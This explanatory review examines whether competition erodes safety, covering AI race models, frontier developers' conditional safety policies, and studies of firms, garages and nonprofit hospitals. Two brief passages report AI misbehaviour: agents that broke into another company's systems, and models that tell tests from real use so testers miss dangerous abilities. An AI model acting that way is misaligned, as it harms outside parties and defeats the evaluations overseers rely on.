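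Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back when the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%. Below about 17%, both deploy that version immediately. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore start a race between them.

The answers differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about who can cause harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, only the winner's AI matters, and when capabilities are known the leader always wins, so a distant follower is harmless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower can deploy and cause a disaster while it is still behind. They also assume that knowledge makes a given technology safer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team is safer only because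 it can take more precautions without losing the race. Aghion and colleagues leave out disasters and require a follower to catch up before it can take the lead.

Today's AI market is closer to Stafford and colleagues' model on the first point, because a second-rate AI system that helps someone write malicious software does harm whoever leads the market. But a developer that catches up by distilling a rival's system may copy its abilities without learning what the rival found out about their dangers. Enmity is also usually lower between companies than between hostile states, so a struggling AI firm may have less reason to gamble than the states in the model.

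### An experiment with an artificial race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played company leaders in a technology race, in pairs. Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had moved further won a prize worth £2.

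Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the winner, but not the loser, would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

The average player chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Safe more often at 90%. Players' taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the other two.

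The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, and it is weak. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Simpler versions assumed that a lead had the same effect whatever the players had just done. In those, being ahead was associated with slightly *more* Unsafe play, though not significantly.

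The evidence that players copied their opponents is somewhat stronger. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe in the next round were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for that, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was not quite statistically significant.

The rules gave players a strong reason to cut safety a little. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win outright with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99 units. Choosing Safe throughout would produce a tie worth 59 units. Few markets reward such a small lead so generously, and risking two pounds is very different from risking a company's survival. The experiment reasonably illustrates how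 recklessness might spread between rivals, but it doesn't settle whether leaders or followers cut more safety.

### Policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have safety policies that take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall level of danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

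Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, dropped that promise and added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

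Armstrong and colleagues' formula ties safety to the size of the lead in the same way. OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival does, so it is more like the copying in the experiment. Both clauses let a company lower its standards under pressure, but they would apply at different times. If a careless rival released a dangerous model while still far behind, OpenAI's clause could apply at once, whereas Anthropic would still have the lead that makes a pause possible.

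According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by an AI governance research centre, Anthropic's main justification was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind and less responsible ones could take the lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's warning that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

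This reasoning increases what the race models call enmity, which is how bad a developer thinks it would be for a rival to win. An ordinary company that loses to a rival loses sales, but one that believes its rivals are reckless expects something much worse. That gives it a stronger reason to keep up, which can make even a careful developer less careful.

There is a good argument that developers should make their safety promises conditional. Promising to be cautious if rivals are too gives those rivals a reason to follow, which unconditional caution doesn't. For that to work, the rivals have to know the condition and be able to check whether the others have met it. A company also shouldn't present a conditional promise as an unconditional one. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy read as unconditional and called the change "massive".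 In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other developer should make such a promise if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, and in March Stanford HAI reported it slightly ahead of OpenAI on the Arena leaderboard. That timing fits the close-rival models better than the desperate-laggard one. However, a policy only states what a company will allow itself to do, and Anthropic may have changed its rules without testing its next model any less.

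### Leaders' and followers' safety practices

Leading developers score higher in published ratings of safety practice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received a D or lower.

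We would expect this pattern if followers cut corners to catch up, but there are other explanations. The grades depend partly on what a company publishes, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes little will score badly. Chinese developers work under different laws and have different disclosure habits. Fixed costs may explain some of the difference for a small developer, but hardly for Meta or Alibaba, which could easily pay for more testing. Their managers may just think the dangers are smaller than Anthropic thinks they are.

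A single set of grades can't separate the effect of a company's position in the race from the effect of its convictions about safety. That would require following the same company as its position changed. If falling behind causes carelessness, a developer that loses its lead should start to test less, and one that catches up should start to test more.

But ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta held back a model over safety and security worries even though it was not leading the race. The account comes from Meta's chief executive, who was then arguing that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown.

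### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's call and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

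These replies are weak evidence of a willingness to slow down. A slowdown that kept everyone in their present positions would suit a leader, while one that held back only the most capable models would suit a follower, so Altman and Musk could both support the idea while hoping for different versions of it. So far the companies have promised to let evaluators in, which costs much less than delaying a model. OpenAI paused some training on its own that summer, but only after its agents had broken into another company's systems.

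Evaluators could help with the problem in the race models by telling developers only whether their rivals are keeping to agreed precautions. Each developer would then have less reason to fear being undercut, and one that had promised to take precautions as long as its rivals did would know whether they were doing so. Telling developers how capable their rivals' unreleased models are could make a close race more dangerous.

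The position in Anthropic's share prospectus is narrower than the essay's title suggests. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will bring in the evaluators but won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own, because it thinks the other measures are useless unless the whole industry takes part. He also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. This may be because a prospectus has to reassure investors, whereas an essay on AI risk may exaggerate the company's willingness to make sacrifices.

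The position is hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that Anthropic drives at 90 miles an hour when it could go 200, which suggests the company is already slowing down on its own. Both statements can be true if 90 is fast enough to keep up with OpenAI. But then Anthropic's caution depends on OpenAI's speed, and if OpenAI sped up to 120, Anthropic would have to choose between keeping up and maintaining its precautions.

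## Does competition raise or lower spending on responsible conduct?

Most of the race models treat safety as something a developer gives up to move faster. In ordinary industries, responsible conduct can also win customers, so economists disagree about whether tougher competition raises or lowers spending on it. Becker's reasoning about employers with costly preferences implies that spending falls, because new rivals push prices down and firms lose the rents that paid for good conduct. The opposing prediction is that firms with more rivals may spend more on good conduct to attract customers.

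Evidence supports both predictions. Much of it concerns *corporate social responsibility* (CSR), a loose term for what firms do for employees, customers, the environment or society beyond what the law requires.

### Studies that find better conduct

*When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (Fernández-Kranz and Santaló, 2010) found that companies had better social ratings in industries where sales were less concentrated in a few firms. Ratings also rose when imports took a larger share of the market, and firms in more competitive industries polluted less. Ratings varied more between firms in more competitive industries, which fits the idea that some firms use good conduct to stand out.

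The comparison between industries is weak evidence that competition caused the difference. A chief executive who thinks long-term may favour both CSR and a sheltered industry, and a company may use CSR to keep rivals out. The working-paper version partly addresses these problems by using changes in import tariffs, which companies don't set, to isolate the effect of imports. The results also depend on which kind of conduct researchers count. Of two other teams that used the same kind of data, one found that competition was associated with better treatment of shareholders and employees but not of anyone else, and the other found no link between competition and corporate philanthropy.

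Flammer's *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2015) relies entirely on 34 large cuts in US import tariffs during the 1990s, which lowered the average tariff from 2.6% to 1.3%. She matched each of 254 affected companies with a similar company whose industry kept its protection, and compared how their conduct changed over the following three years. She measured conduct by the number of "strengths" that the ratings firm KLD credited to each company, such as good employee benefits.

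The companies started with an average of 1.75 strengths. Those that lost protection then gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than the companies they were matched with, or 18% to 23% of the starting average. The effect was more than twice as large for companies that sold to consumers as for those that sold to other businesses.

About 84% of the increase was related to employees and customers, and most of the rest to the environment. The part related to society at large rose by only 0.001 strengths. So the companies treated people better when those people could reward them for it.

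A count of strengths doesn't measure spending, and it leaves out the "concerns" that KLD also recorded, so a company could score higher while behaving worse in other ways. Flammer also needed ratings from before and after each tariff cut, which excluded any company that closed within a year. The companies were mostly large and probably had more money to spare than a small firm close to losing money.

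She argues that the extra CSR must have been worthwhile, partly because economists such as Alchian and Friedman hold that competition makes firms efficient. We can't use that argument here because it depends on markets selecting against unprofitable conduct, which is the claim in question. She also relies on a review of earlier research, in which CSR's overall effect on financial performance was positive but small.

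*Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that engaged in misconduct later did worse in the market, but the effect was only significant when they faced competition. This makes sense, because customers who dislike a firm's conduct can't leave unless another firm offers what they need. They also have to find out about the misconduct.

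Comparisons between countries are less consistent. *Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* used data from 48 countries between 2002 and 2015 and found that firms did more CSR when competition intensified, especially where social norms favoured CSR. But Ioannou and Serafeim (2012) had found that companies scored lower on CSR in countries whose laws promoted competition. Neither result is strong evidence alone, because countries differ in many other ways.

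### Studies that find worse conduct

The best evidence that competition can corrupt firms comes from vehicle emissions testing in New York State, which requires cars to pass a test and licenses private garages to carry it out. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Drivers want their cars to pass regardless of emissions, and a garage that fails a car risks losing years of repair work. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year.

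One more garage within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 points after allowing for differences between cars and neighbourhoods. Only 7% of cars failed, so each extra competitor led garages to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

Garages in busy areas might pass more cars for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. A garage can clear a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which take time to become ready again. The rules allowed two unready indicators for cars built up to 2000 but only one for later cars, which made cheating harder on the later cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. Competition also didn't make testing more lenient at facilities that had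 no customers to lose because they tested only their owners' vehicles, such as those run by police departments and universities.

New garages responded about four times as strongly to competition as established ones. They were stricter than established garages when they had no rivals nearby, but the estimates imply that they were more lenient with five or more rivals. Three quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they had good reason to worry about losing customers. We can't tell from these results whether strict garages were more likely to close or garages became lenient to avoid closing.

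The main weakness is that the researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it. New York also fixes the price of a test, so a garage can't win customers by charging less. Leniency may matter less where firms can compete on price.

Duanmu, Bu and Pittman (2018), in *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance?*, found a similar decline in environmental performance among a large sample of Chinese manufacturers from 2000 to 2005. To estimate the effect of competition, they used China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, which increased competition in its industries. Their performance ratings covered hazardous waste, recycling, pollution accidents and public complaints. The decline was larger among firms that competed by keeping costs low than among those that tried to offer something distinctive.

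They suggest that Chinese buyers at the time cared mainly about price and had little reliable information about how cleanly a product was made. Counterfeits were also common, which made it harder to profit from a good reputation. A firm that spent money on cleaner production would therefore have raised its costs without attracting many customers. But joining the WTO changed much more than competition at home. It also opened export markets, for example, and the effects of such changes on pollution are hard to separate.

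### Buyers who pay for cleaner cars

If buyers' wishes explain the difference between these results, competition should improve conduct more where buyers care about it. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*. They combined patents from more than 8,500 car-industry firms across about 40 countries with measures of competition and of people's willingness to pay for a better environment.

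Their theory builds on the earlier argument that fierce competition gives evenly matched rivals more reason to pull ahead, in this case by making greener products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers will pay $500 more for a cleaner car. If two carmakers sell identical cars and compete fiercely, they earn almost nothing, so the first to offer a cleaner car could gain up to $500 per car. If competition is mild and each already earns $300 per car, a firm that earns $500 with the cleaner car gains only $200. But if buyers don't care how clean a car is, a firm gains nothing from making a cleaner one in either market.

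The results fit this account. Firms whose buyers had greener attitudes produced more clean inventions, and the effect was stronger where competition was strong. Plausible increases in green attitudes and competition together could encourage clean invention as much as a large rise in fuel prices.

However, patents record inventions rather than emissions, and competition can increase pollution by making cars cheaper, so people buy more. Attitudes and competition also weren't randomly assigned. For instance, countries with greener voters may have stricter environmental laws, which would give carmakers another reason to develop clean engines.

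### Experiments on markets and morals

In laboratory markets, researchers can change the amount of competition while holding everything else fixed. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) let sellers choose between a cheap product that took money from a third participant and a more expensive one that reduced this harm. Buyers then decided which to buy.

In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the responsible product, and buyers paid extra for it. Adding competition between sellers or limiting what buyers knew generally made little difference. Participants in Switzerland and China showed similar concern for others outside the market, but the harmful product was significantly more common in the Chinese markets. In both countries, people showed less concern for the third participant when buying than when making a comparable choice on their own.

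The harm in this experiment was simple, certain and visible. It is easier to pay to avoid that kind of harm than to pay to avoid a small chance of a distant disaster, so the experiment's design may explain part of the result.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues measured how much such design choices matter. They invited research teams to propose experiments, picked 45 of the 95 designs at random and divided 18,123 online participants among them. Overall, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation. If 50 people in 100 would behave well without competition, an effect of that size means about 47 would with it.

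The effect varied more between experimental designs than chance would explain, so a single experiment is a poor guide to the general effect. This is another reason to be cautious about Fernández Domingos and Han's artificial AI race. The pooled result is better evidence that competition has a small average effect on individuals, but few of the participants' choices resembled those of a company with staff, investors and a reputation.

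### What decides the direction

The best-known version of the pessimistic argument is Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), whose examples include child labour and bribery. If children work for less than adults, firms that employ them can sell for less, and a firm that refuses may lose its customers. This can happen even if its rivals are no greedier or less moral, because competition gives every firm the same reason to cut costs. Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, arguing that competition makes societies richer and that richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

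This argument leaves out that competition also thins profit margins, which partly protects good conduct. When customers switch more easily, a firm gains more of them by taking a shortcut but earns less from each. In *The Morality of Markets* (2024), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole show that these two effects can cancel out, so that tougher competition doesn't change the behavior of profitable firms.

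A simplified version shows why. Suppose a firm has q customers and would gain k more for every dollar it took off its price. At the most profitable price, its margin on each customer is q/k dollars, because a further dollar off would lose as much on existing customers as it earned from new ones. A shortcut worth v dollars to each customer would attract about kv new customers, and would therefore earn the firm

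(q/k) × kv = qv.

The gain from a shortcut does not depend on k, which measures how easily customers switch. Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers and a shortcut is worth 50 cents to each of them. If k is 100, the margin is $10 and the shortcut attracts 50 customers, for a gain of $500. If k is 500, the margin falls to $2 but the shortcut attracts 250 customers, so the gain is still $500.

If the government fixed the price so that the margin stayed at $10, those 250 customers would bring in $2,500. This may be why competition did so much damage in New York, although garages could still compete on the price of repairs.

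The protection also fails when a firm's precautions cost more than its margin, as Careful's did in the earlier thin-margin example. Dewatripont and Tirole therefore find that intense competition may force the most ethical suppliers, including some nonprofits, to lower their standards. In Thanassoulis's (2022) model, however, even a market with many small firms need not encourage misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by focusing on a niche.

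The studies above look less contradictory once we group them by who gains from good conduct and whether buyers can see it and want it.

| Study | Who gains from good conduct | Can buyers see it? | Do buyers want it? | Effect of competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flammer | Mostly employees and customers | Often | Often | Better conduct |
| Bennett and colleagues | People who breathe the air | Yes | No | Worse conduct |
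| Duanmu and colleagues | Mostly people near the factories | Rarely | Mostly no | Worse conduct |
| Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues | Everyone, through cleaner air | Yes | In some countries | Cleaner inventions where buyers care |
| Bartling and colleagues | A third participant | In most versions | Many do | Little change |

This explanation is plausible, but it was devised after the results were known. The studies differ in country, decade and method, and none of them varied all these conditions in one market. The evidence on carmakers does give it some support, because within that single industry the effect of competition depended on what buyers wanted.

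The garages show that giving buyers more information can make things worse. Drivers learned from their results how strict a garage was, and some then avoided the strict ones. Information encourages good conduct only if the people who receive it want good conduct, or if others, such as regulators, can act on it.

### A model of AI products

Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and competing product firms contains both of the original predictions. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. The product firms then negotiate separately over what to pay for it, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. If N is the amount of safety data behind an agency's chatbot, its cost per unit sold is

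c = a + b/Nᵝ.

Here b is what accidents cost the agency if it does only the minimum training, β measures how quickly extra data reduces that cost, and a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model.

An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand at its rivals' expense. Each agency therefore has a reason to invest more in safety than would be best for the agencies as a group, since part of its gain comes from its rivals' losses. But more rivals also mean that each agency sells less and earns less on each sale, so it saves less money by preventing accidents.

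The table applies Tsoy's formulas to a market of fixed size. It assumes that β is 1 and that the agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and do some safety training of their own. It shows safety relative to the level that would maximise the industry's profit with two agencies.

| Number of agencies | Safety that maximises industry profit | Safety each agency chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
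| 2 | 100 | 129 |
| 5 | 54 | 103 |

With five agencies, each chooses nearly twice as much safety as would be best for the industry, but 20% less than with two. So the finding that competition makes product firms "overinvest" in safety doesn't mean that adding competitors makes products safer.

The provider's incentives differ because its safety training benefits every agency it supplies. The more agencies there are, the more that training is worth, and with enough of them the provider may do all the safety work itself. But it receives only part of the benefit in fees. The agencies might pay for more safety if they acted together, but each negotiates alone.

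The model has only one provider, so it can't show what happens when Careful and Quick both sell AI models to the same agencies. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful. The last assumption removes much of the safety cost that could put Careful at a disadvantage.

The most important number for outsiders is b, because it includes only the harm that costs the agency money. When β is 1, the level of safety the agency chooses rises with the square root of b, so if it pays for only 1% of the damage its chatbot does, it will choose a tenth of the safety it would choose if it paid for all of it. If it pays for none, it has no reason to do more than the minimum, however many rivals it has.

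A government can raise b by fining firms for accidents, or it can set a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, neither reduces total safety investment as long as everyone stays in the market. But both reduce profits, and a very strict rule could make firms stop using the AI model or drive out its provider.

### Reliability and the protection of outsiders

Customers of AI companies want models that follow instructions, write working code and don't delete their files. They often discover failures quickly, and can switch to another model if the failures continue. Competition should therefore encourage developers to spend on this kind of safety, and some of the business demand for Anthropic's Claude may be a result of such spending.

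Customers have less reason to pay for protecting other people. Bengio and colleagues distinguish malfunctions, which include unreliable answers, from malicious use, such as scams and blackmail. Malicious use mostly harms people other than the customer. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons protects the public, but a biologist who pays for the model may notice the filter only when it blocks a legitimate question.

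Like a driver whose car has failed its test, that biologist can take her business elsewhere. But the comparison is imperfect, because AI companies can set their own prices and a filter that rarely refuses harmless questions will annoy few customers. Competition puts more pressure on precautions that take a lot of time or computing power, since these can delay or weaken the model for every customer.

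Even customers who care about strangers would find it hard to compare developers on safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. Customers have little chance of spotting abilities that a developer's own testers can miss. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, but most risk management is still voluntary.

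Some precautions protect both customers and outsiders. An AI agent that stays within its instructions is less likely to damage its owner's files or break into someone else's computer. Security that keeps intruders away from customers' data may also stop them from stealing the model. Outsiders benefit from these precautions even if customers pay for them only to protect themselves. Competition most threatens the precautions that only outsiders need, such as filters against weapons research or a delay to study a danger that customers will never notice.

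A developer's total safety budget can hide a shift between spending on reliability and spending on protecting outsiders. Suppose a developer spends 4% of its revenue on each. If competition pushes reliability spending up to 7% and spending on outsiders down to 2%, the total rises from 8% to 9% even though the share spent on protecting outsiders has halved. The companies Flammer studied showed a milder version of this. Their overall scores rose by about a fifth, but their conduct towards society at large didn't improve. To find out what competition does to AI safety, researchers would need developers to report the two kinds of spending separately.

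Rules can also change what firms compete on. New York's garages were just as keen to please the owners of newer cars, but those cars faced a stricter test that was harder to cheat on, and extra competitors had almost no effect on their pass rate. If governments could enforce a similar standard for protecting outsiders, AI developers could still compete hard on reliability.

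## Do nonprofits under competition come to behave like for-profit firms?

Most of the firms in those studies have owners who can keep the profit from a shortcut. A nonprofit can also make a profit, but it cannot legally pay that profit to the people who control it. If competition makes nonprofits behave like for-profit firms, an AI developer's legal form will do little to keep it from cutting safety precautions.

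American hospitals offer a good test because nonprofits, for-profit companies and local governments all run general hospitals, often in the same city, selling similar services and billing the same insurers. Horwitz and Nichols (2007), in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, report that nonprofits made up 64% of urban general hospitals in 1988 and 65% in 2005, while the for-profit share rose from 18% to 19%. So competition didn't eliminate nonprofit hospitals in those years, but it may have changed how they behaved.

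### One payment formula, three kinds of owner

In 1990, California created a programme that paid hospitals extra for treating many poor patients. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who had no insurance or were on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The year after it qualified, it received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million by admitting a few more poor patients. Uninsured patients counted towards the threshold but brought no daily payment, so Medicaid patients became far more attractive to hospitals.

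In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (2000), Mark Duggan followed 397 California hospitals through the change. Public hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from 42.5% in 1990 to 29.3% in 1995, while their share of uninsured patients rose from 38% to 48%. Private hospitals were taking the Medicaid patients who had become profitable and leaving uninsured patients to the public hospitals.

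Medicaid was also expanding at the time, so Duggan estimated how many Medicaid patients each hospital would have had if people from each neighbourhood had kept using the same hospitals. He then compared hospitals that could easily qualify for the payments with those that had few poor patients. Among the hospitals that stood to gain, the programme added about 540 Medicaid patients a year at for-profits and about 700 at nonprofits, a difference that could easily be chance. Public hospitals hardly responded, because local governments cut these hospitals' subsidies by about a dollar for every dollar the programme paid.

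Nonprofit hospitals could keep the money. For every $100 they received between 1992 and 1995, their net worth rose by $85, nearly all of it in financial assets. They spent no measurable part of the windfall on buildings, equipment or running costs. Duggan concludes that managers of nonprofit hospitals were no more altruistic than managers of for-profit ones.

Duggan's evidence that nonprofits responded to financial incentives is stronger than his evidence about their motives. Few for-profits received large payments, so his comparison of what the two groups did with the money is imprecise. For-profits could have saved much less of each $100 than nonprofits, or much more. Nonprofits may also have been saving for lean years, and Duggan's data end too soon to show what they did with the money later.

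The similarity isn't evidence that competition made nonprofits greedier, either. California gave every private hospital the same reason to admit Medicaid patients, and a nonprofit with no rival nearby might have responded the same way. To isolate the effect of competition, we need to compare nonprofits that face the same payment rules but have different competitors nearby.

### What for-profit neighbours change

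*Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2002) found that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded significantly more strongly to California's payments than nonprofits elsewhere. Duggan found that differences in financial constraints didn't explain this, and thought tougher competition probably did. Where more of the nearby hospitals were for-profit, the make-up of nonprofits' governing boards also suggested a greater interest in profit. Competition may therefore affect who runs a nonprofit as well as what its managers can afford to do.

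In *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, Silverman and Skinner (2001) studied *upcoding*, in which a hospital bills for a costlier diagnosis than the patient's condition justifies. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid about $2,000 more for some respiratory infections than for ordinary pneumonia, and the two are often hard to tell apart. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these cases billed in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed nonprofit, 23 points at those that stayed for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

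Silverman and Skinner found some evidence that nonprofits in heavily for-profit markets upcoded almost as much as their for-profit rivals. After 1996, lawsuits and bad publicity sharply reduced upcoding. The law can therefore change how hospitals behave even when ownership and competition stay the same, and a researcher who overlooked the lawsuits might attribute the decline to competition or good management.

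Horwitz and Nichols provide the broadest evidence, from surveys of urban hospitals between 1988 and 2005. They compared the provision of 45 medical services in markets where for-profits had more than 15% of the business and markets where they had less than 10%. Nonprofits in the markets with more for-profits offered more of the profitable services and fewer of the unprofitable ones, after adjusting for differences in hospitals and local populations.

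| Service | Usually profitable? | Change in nonprofits' chance of offering it where for-profits were common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-heart surgery | Yes | +4.8 percentage points |
| MRI scans | Yes | +5.8 points |
| HIV/AIDS treatment | No | −5.9 points |
| Emergency psychiatric care | No | −6.0 points |

The most persuasive case is home health care, which was profitable from about 1993 until Congress cut Medicare payments in 1997. During those years, nonprofits in markets with many for-profits were more likely to offer it than other nonprofits were, but the difference disappeared soon after the cut. A lasting difference between the markets, such as richer patients, would not explain why the gap appeared and disappeared as payments changed.

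But the evidence is weaker when Horwitz and Nichols follow the same cities over time. Most of the estimates point the same way, but almost none are statistically significant, perhaps because the mix of owners in a city changes little. For-profits may also choose cities where profitable services would have flourished anyway.

A nonprofit can change its services in this way without changing its aims. Suppose a nonprofit hospital makes a profit of $10 million a year on heart surgery and uses it to cover losses of $6 million on psychiatric emergencies and $4 million on HIV treatment. A for-profit hospital then opens nearby and takes half the heart patients. The nonprofit now has only $5 million to cover $10 million of losses, so it must close a service or find a new source of profit, even if its managers care about psychiatric patients as much as before.

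Horwitz and Nichols think this account fits their results best. If nonprofits were trying to fill gaps in what the whole market offered, they would provide more unprofitable care where for-profits avoided it. If they pursued profit as for-profits do, their neighbours' ownership should make no difference. Horwitz and Nichols can't rule out a mixture, in which some nonprofits pursue profit and others treat as many patients as they can afford.

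A rival could take the business that pays for an AI developer's safety work, and a mission statement wouldn't replace that income.

### Differences that last, and influence in the other direction

Competition has not made nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals identical. *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?* (Horwitz, 2005) examined more than 30 services between 1988 and 2000 and found that hospitals with different types of owner specialised in services according to profitability. Horwitz concluded that different aims explained this better than different access to capital. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) found that rural nonprofits offered more unprofitable services than rural for-profits and responded less to changes in a service's profitability.

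Healthcare Dive reports that a later study by the same researchers still found for-profits much less likely to offer psychiatric emergency care, HIV treatment or hospice care. Nonprofits and public hospitals again behaved more like for-profits where for-profits were common. However, *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks?* (2017) argues that earlier studies had not established consistent, meaningful differences between nonprofit and for-profit behaviour.

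Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Nonprofit and for-profit hospitals both respond to a large new payment and use market power. Simpson and Shin, for example, found that nonprofit hospitals charged more when they had fewer or more distant competitors. Ownership has a larger effect on the services hospitals offer, which managers can control more easily than the fees insurers pay.

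Nonprofits can also improve the quality of their for-profit competitors. Families often struggle to judge the quality of a nursing home, and some choose a nonprofit because it has less to gain from cheating them. The remaining customers are better informed, so for-profits have to offer decent care to keep them. Grabowski and Hirth tested this idea in *Competitive spillovers across non-profit and for-profit nursing homes* (2003). After adjusting for the fact that nonprofits don't choose their locations at random, they found that a larger nonprofit share of the market improved quality at for-profit homes.

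But rivals can also respond to good conduct by doing less of it. Horwitz and Nichols cite a 2002 study by Clement, White and colleagues in which for-profit hospitals provided less free care when nonprofits provided more. The difference may be that free care, unlike quality, doesn't win paying customers. If so, Careful might push Quick to make a more reliable product, but Quick might leave the research that protects outsiders to Careful.

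### How a nonprofit can survive for-profit competition

*The nonprofit sector and industry performance* (Lakdawalla and Philipson, 2006) argues that nonprofits have a competitive advantage over for-profits, even though we might expect the cost of charity to let for-profits drive them out.

In their theory, a nonprofit's managers care about output as well as profit. Suppose they value each patient treated at θ dollars, in addition to the price p that the hospital receives. They will keep admitting patients until the cost of treating one more, c, equals p + θ. That is the same as

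p = c − θ,

so the hospital behaves like a profit-maximising firm whose costs are θ lower. It admits patients whom a for-profit would turn away as slightly unprofitable.

A nonprofit hospital whose managers care about patients still needs money to pay its nurses. American nonprofits get tax exemptions, and some have endowments. Suppose for-profit hospitals need $10,000 per patient to cover their costs and give investors an acceptable return. They enter the market when the price is higher and leave when it's lower, so the price stays near $10,000. A nonprofit with the same costs and a tax exemption worth $300 per patient can spend $300 more on each patient and still break even, and the for-profits leave first if demand falls.

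The for-profit is the *marginal* firm here, the one that only just finds it worthwhile to stay, and its costs set the price. The nonprofit survives because that price has to cover costs that the nonprofit doesn't have. This protects nonprofits only while there are too few of them to serve the whole market. If they could treat everyone, competition between them could push the price down to $9,700 and leave nothing for extra care.

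Horwitz and Nichols object that the theory assumes a fixed number of altruistic founders and an unlimited supply of profit-seeking ones, and that its conclusion changes if either assumption does. The theory also implies that only for-profits adjust when market conditions change, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that nonprofits offer different services when for-profits operate nearby.

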